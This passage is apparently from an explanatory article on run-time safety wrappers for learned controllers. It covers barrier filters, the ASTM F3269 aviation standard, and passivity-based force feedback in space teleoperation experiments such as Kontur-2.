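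Barrier filters around learned controllers have a more limited service record. Hobbs and colleagues give one working example of a barrier filter, the Robotarium, a group of laboratory robots that people can use remotely. Work on spacecraft is at the bench-test stage. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of neural networks for inspecting another spacecraft, run with barrier filters on three commercial processors and one radiation-tolerant one. The network and a filter with a predefined safe set together produced a command in under 20 milliseconds. This answers the objection that space processors are too slow, but it doesn't show how the filters perform in orbit.

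### The aviation standard

Aviation engineers now have a common design framework for these wrappers, the standards body ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is the second edition of standard F3269, first published in 2017, and ASTM lists it as active. It is mainly for uncrewed aircraft, though parts may apply to crewed ones.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the design from inside the working group and trace it to Sha's simplex architecture. One component checks incoming data, a second monitors the aircraft, a third makes the switch and a fourth carries out the recovery. Engineers must develop all four to the assurance level that the untrusted function would have needed. For instance, if a neural network does a job in which failure could be catastrophic, the wrapper must meet the most demanding level.

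The standard also requires designers to provide a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition in which the untrusted function will operate. Where either is missing, they must add it or forbid operation there. A learned controller that flies well at low speed could not be used there if the only recovery manoeuvre needs high speed.

The appendices to the ASTM standard include a ground-collision system and a machine-learning autopilot as worked examples. ASTM also allows a human to serve as the recovery function, as on the X-62A. It expects the standard to help regulators accept functions that are difficult to certify by ordinary methods, and to let developers update those functions with less recertification. But the standard is a design method, and its examples are not evidence that any aircraft with a learned controller has passed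 certification.

### Force feedback from orbit

The best public record of energy-based wrappers outside ordinary laboratories comes from astronauts controlling robots on Earth. In the Kontur-2 project, a cosmonaut on the International Space Station used a force-feedback joystick to move robots in Germany and Russia. The German Aerospace Center (DLR)'s *Kontur-2* reports that he felt the forces when a robot touched something.

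DLR (2015) reports an average delay of 30 milliseconds and some lost data packets in tests that August. A person would hardly notice such a delay, but if 30 milliseconds was the round trip, the 1,000-newton-per-metre spring in the earlier delay example would create about 0.06 joules in each one-second cycle. DLR countered this with time-domain passivity control, which Hannaford and Ryu introduced for haptics. The rehearsal went smoothly, and the session ended when the station passed out of range of the ground antenna.

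In 2019 the astronaut Luca Parmitano controlled a more capable robot from the station. Silicon Republic's *ESA takes another step towards ‘touching’ things remotely in space* reports that he used it to pick up and feel rock samples in a mock lunar landscape in the Netherlands. This system also combined force feedback with passivity.

These sessions show that passivity methods can work over a real space link, with delays and missing data that the engineers did not choose. But they were planned demonstrations by trained operators, and the agencies that ran them also publicised their success. An operator who feels the handle behaving oddly can slow down or let go, whereas a learned policy could keep commanding movements that hold the damper at its limit.

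There appears to be no public record of an energy tank in routine service around a learned policy. The tests on doors, mazes and connectors ran for tens or hundreds of trials, so they cannot show how often a tank would stop a robot over months of work, or whether operators would respond by raising the energy budget until the tank no longer gave useful protection.
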